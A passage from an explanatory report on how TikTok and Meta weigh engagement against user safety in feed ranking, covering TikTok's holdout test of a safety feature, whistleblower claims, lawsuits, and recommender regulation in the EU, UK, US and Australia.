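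TikTok wrote the document in March 2023, after Bloomberg Businessweek asked about teenagers' safety. It is about Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York who was in the control group and died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok reviewed the 7,563 videos Chase had seen in the last two weeks of his life. About 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles but broke no rules, and almost 10% broke the rules. Most of the videos would have passed if each had been checked separately against the rules, so a change that looked at runs of videos mattered.

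TikTok says the test was routine and that it has since refined its testing. It told Bloomberg that it is "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users" and invests heavily in detecting and removing content that breaks its rules.

Companies use holdouts because, without a comparison group, they can't separate the slow effects of one change from everything else that happened that year. YouTube needed one to see that its loss of watch time was temporary. A holdout can also show that a safety feature doesn't work.

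A former TikTok trust and safety team leader told Bloomberg that such tests are common, but that TikTok's control group was too large and should have excluded minors and material such as suicide videos. TikTok didn't respond directly to those points.

Some arithmetic supports the complaint about size. If 1% of users were stuck in a run of harmful videos and the change halved that share (both figures are invented), about 4,800 people per group would be enough to detect the improvement, by the rule of thumb used earlier for surveys. Changes in daily use are much harder to detect. If TikTok had 150 million US users and 60% opened the app on a given day, a control group of 15 million would be enough to detect a change of about 0.04 percentage points in that day's figure, and a group of 1.5 million would be enough to detect a change of about 0.11 points. Using the smaller group would have protected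 13.5 million more people. It would have made the engagement estimate about three times less precise and hardly affected the safety estimate.

The internal document recommended limiting the groups left without the protection to under 1% of users and the tests to seven days. Withholding the protection from 1.5 million people for a week, instead of 15 million for a year, would cut the total time people spent without it by a factor of about 520. But a seven-day test would miss slow benefits like YouTube's, so a company that tested safety changes for only a week would tend to see mostly their drawbacks. Withholding the protection from a small group of adults for several months, with a rule for ending the test early if it hurt them, would address both problems better.

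TikTok gave the safety change to 90% of users, so the holdout doesn't prove that the company sacrificed the change to engagement. No published evidence shows that TikTok later weakened or withdrew it. Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* takes the 90% share as a sign that TikTok already expected the change to be an improvement, since companies usually try new features on a small group first. The same commentary raises the question of whether TikTok would have reversed the change if engagement had fallen, which nobody outside the company can answer.

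One person's feed also can't show what the new version would have done. Pixel Envy concedes that users who had the safer feed probably saw some depressing videos too. Comparing them with users who didn't have it would show the average difference, but the results aren't public.

If Bloomberg's quotations are accurate, TikTok left millions of people, including children, without a protection it had already built, partly to measure engagement. That is less serious than shelving the feature, but the effect on the control group was the same while the test lasted.

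The senators sent TikTok 13 questions and asked for answers by September 1, 2026. They wanted the results of the experiment, every metric TikTok had used to evaluate it and any assessment of the risk to minors. They also asked about every US experiment since 2019 in which TikTok had withheld a safety feature. The question most relevant to ranking was whether TikTok had ever dropped or significantly changed a safety feature after finding that it could affect engagement. If TikTok answered yes and documented it, that would be much stronger evidence of a trade-off than the experiment is.

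TikTok has also released a safety feature that had little effect on use. OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024) reports that average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or 1.4%, in internal tests of a tool that prompted people after 60 minutes of daily use. A project manager wrote that the goal was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", which the tool could do without changing anyone's habits.

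### What insiders told the BBC

In March 2026, the BBC broadcast *Inside the Rage Machine*, a documentary based on interviews with more than a dozen whistleblowers and other insiders from Meta and TikTok. According to Mint, a Meta engineer said that managers had told him to let through more "borderline" content, such as conspiracy theories and misogynistic posts, "because the stock price is down". If true, this would mean a company weakened a harm objective for financial reasons. But it is one unnamed person's account, and the published summaries mention no document or test result confirming it.

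Matt Motyl, a senior Meta researcher, said that Instagram launched Reels, its short-video feature, in 2020 without adequate safeguards. The News International's *Inside TikTok-Meta algorithm war* (2026) cites a research paper that Motyl shared with the BBC. According to the paper, bullying and harassment were 75% more common on Reels than in Instagram's main feed, hate speech was 19% more common, and violence or incitement was 7% more common.

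Meta had measured a problem, but these numbers don't establish its cause. Reels shows people more videos from strangers, which might attract more abuse under any ranking formula. A comparison of two Reels rankings, one safer than the other, would be better evidence about a launch decision. A former senior employee said that Meta had 700 people working on the growth of Reels while it refused safety teams two child-protection specialists and ten more staff for election work. If so, Meta may have favored growth over safety when it assigned staff, before there was a safer ranking to test.

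The claims about TikTok mostly concern moderation. A member of its safety team, whom the BBC called Nick, showed reporters an internal dashboard and said staff had to put some complaints from politicians ahead of reports about children at risk. Ruofan Ding, who worked on TikTok's recommender from 2020 to 2024, said engineers relied on the safety teams to remove harmful videos. Ding began to see borderline videos more often as the company adjusted the algorithm each week. That impression is consistent with many small launches adding up, but it isn't a measurement.

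Both companies deny the claims. Meta called any suggestion that it deliberately amplifies harmful content for financial gain "wrong" and pointed to its spending on safety and its special accounts for teenagers. TikTok called the claims about it "fabricated" and said it doesn't put political content ahead of safety.

### What the courts have found

Courts could settle some of these disputes, because they can compel companies to hand over test results and require the people who made the decisions to testify. In March 2026, a California jury found YouTube and Instagram negligent for targeting children with addictive features and awarded one plaintiff $6 million. TikTok and Snap had settled just before the trial. The verdict supports the claim that the products' design harmed a user, but the reported finding doesn't establish which ranking weights were too low or whether either company had rejected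 a safer formula.

Chase Nasca's parents sued TikTok in 2023. A judge dismissed their case in 2025 under Section 230, a US law that protects online services from liability for much of what their users post. The dismissal was based on that protection, not on a finding that TikTok's recommendations were safe. The parents have appealed.

The Record's *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* describes another trial, under way in August 2026, in which four state attorneys general accused Meta of deliberately making its products addictive to minors. This was still an allegation, and a settlement like those TikTok has reached would end a case without a finding for either side.

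### Limits set by law

The EU's Digital Services Act mainly requires companies to assess the risks of their own choices, rather than to pursue a particular goal or rank in a particular way. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the serious risks their services create, including through their recommender systems. They must do this every year and before releasing any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must then take reasonable and effective measures to reduce the risks, which can include changing the ranking. They must also pay for independent audits.

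The Act doesn't set a ceiling on harmful views or limit how much weight a company gives to engagement. After a result like that of the "bad for the world" test, a company could launch the weaker version and argue that it was a proportionate response. Regulators would then have to show that it was not. The Act does regulate the ranking itself in one respect, by requiring large platforms to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user. That version can help only people who choose it.

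The UK's rules for children regulate ranking more directly. Ofcom, the regulator, issued codes for protecting children under the Online Safety Act, and they took effect in July 2025. Under the codes, services whose recommenders pose a medium or high risk should keep pornography and content likely to promote suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds. They should also give less prominence to other harmful material, such as bullying and violent content. A company may use other measures if it can show that they protect children as the Act requires. A separate children's code from the UK's data protection regulator limits how companies use children's personal data, including as an input to ranking.

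Neither UK code requires a company to maximise children's welfare. Keeping a category of content out of the feed is a hard filter, but it still depends on a classifier detecting that content. A measure that calls for "less prominence" leaves the company to decide how much less, and the company is likely to put that decision through the same kind of launch test.

In the US, the proposed Kids Online Safety Act would require companies to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors, including anxiety, depression and compulsive use. This duty of care would apply to product design, so it could cover the decision to launch a ranking. A Senate committee approved the bill in August 2026, but the House had passed a related bill without the duty in June. The Record considered the Senate bill unlikely to pass in the current session.

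Australia plans to regulate ranking more directly by making chronological feeds the default and algorithmic feeds opt-in (Hutchinson, 2026, *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*). A company could keep engagement as its goal and use the same formula for everyone who opts in. Hutchinson notes that platforms consistently report lower engagement with chronological feeds, and suggests that less scrolling might be good for people.

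Whether the default would also reduce harmful views depends on what the existing ranking does. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study of Twitter users who had kept a chronological feed for years. These users saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than other users, and their rate of "marginally abusive" tweets was about 8% higher. If that rate is a share of the tweets they saw, they still saw about a third fewer abusive tweets in total. In Facebook's 2020 experiment, the fall in use didn't offset the larger share of views going to untrustworthy sources. If views fell as much as time spent, people saw about 36% more content from those sources.
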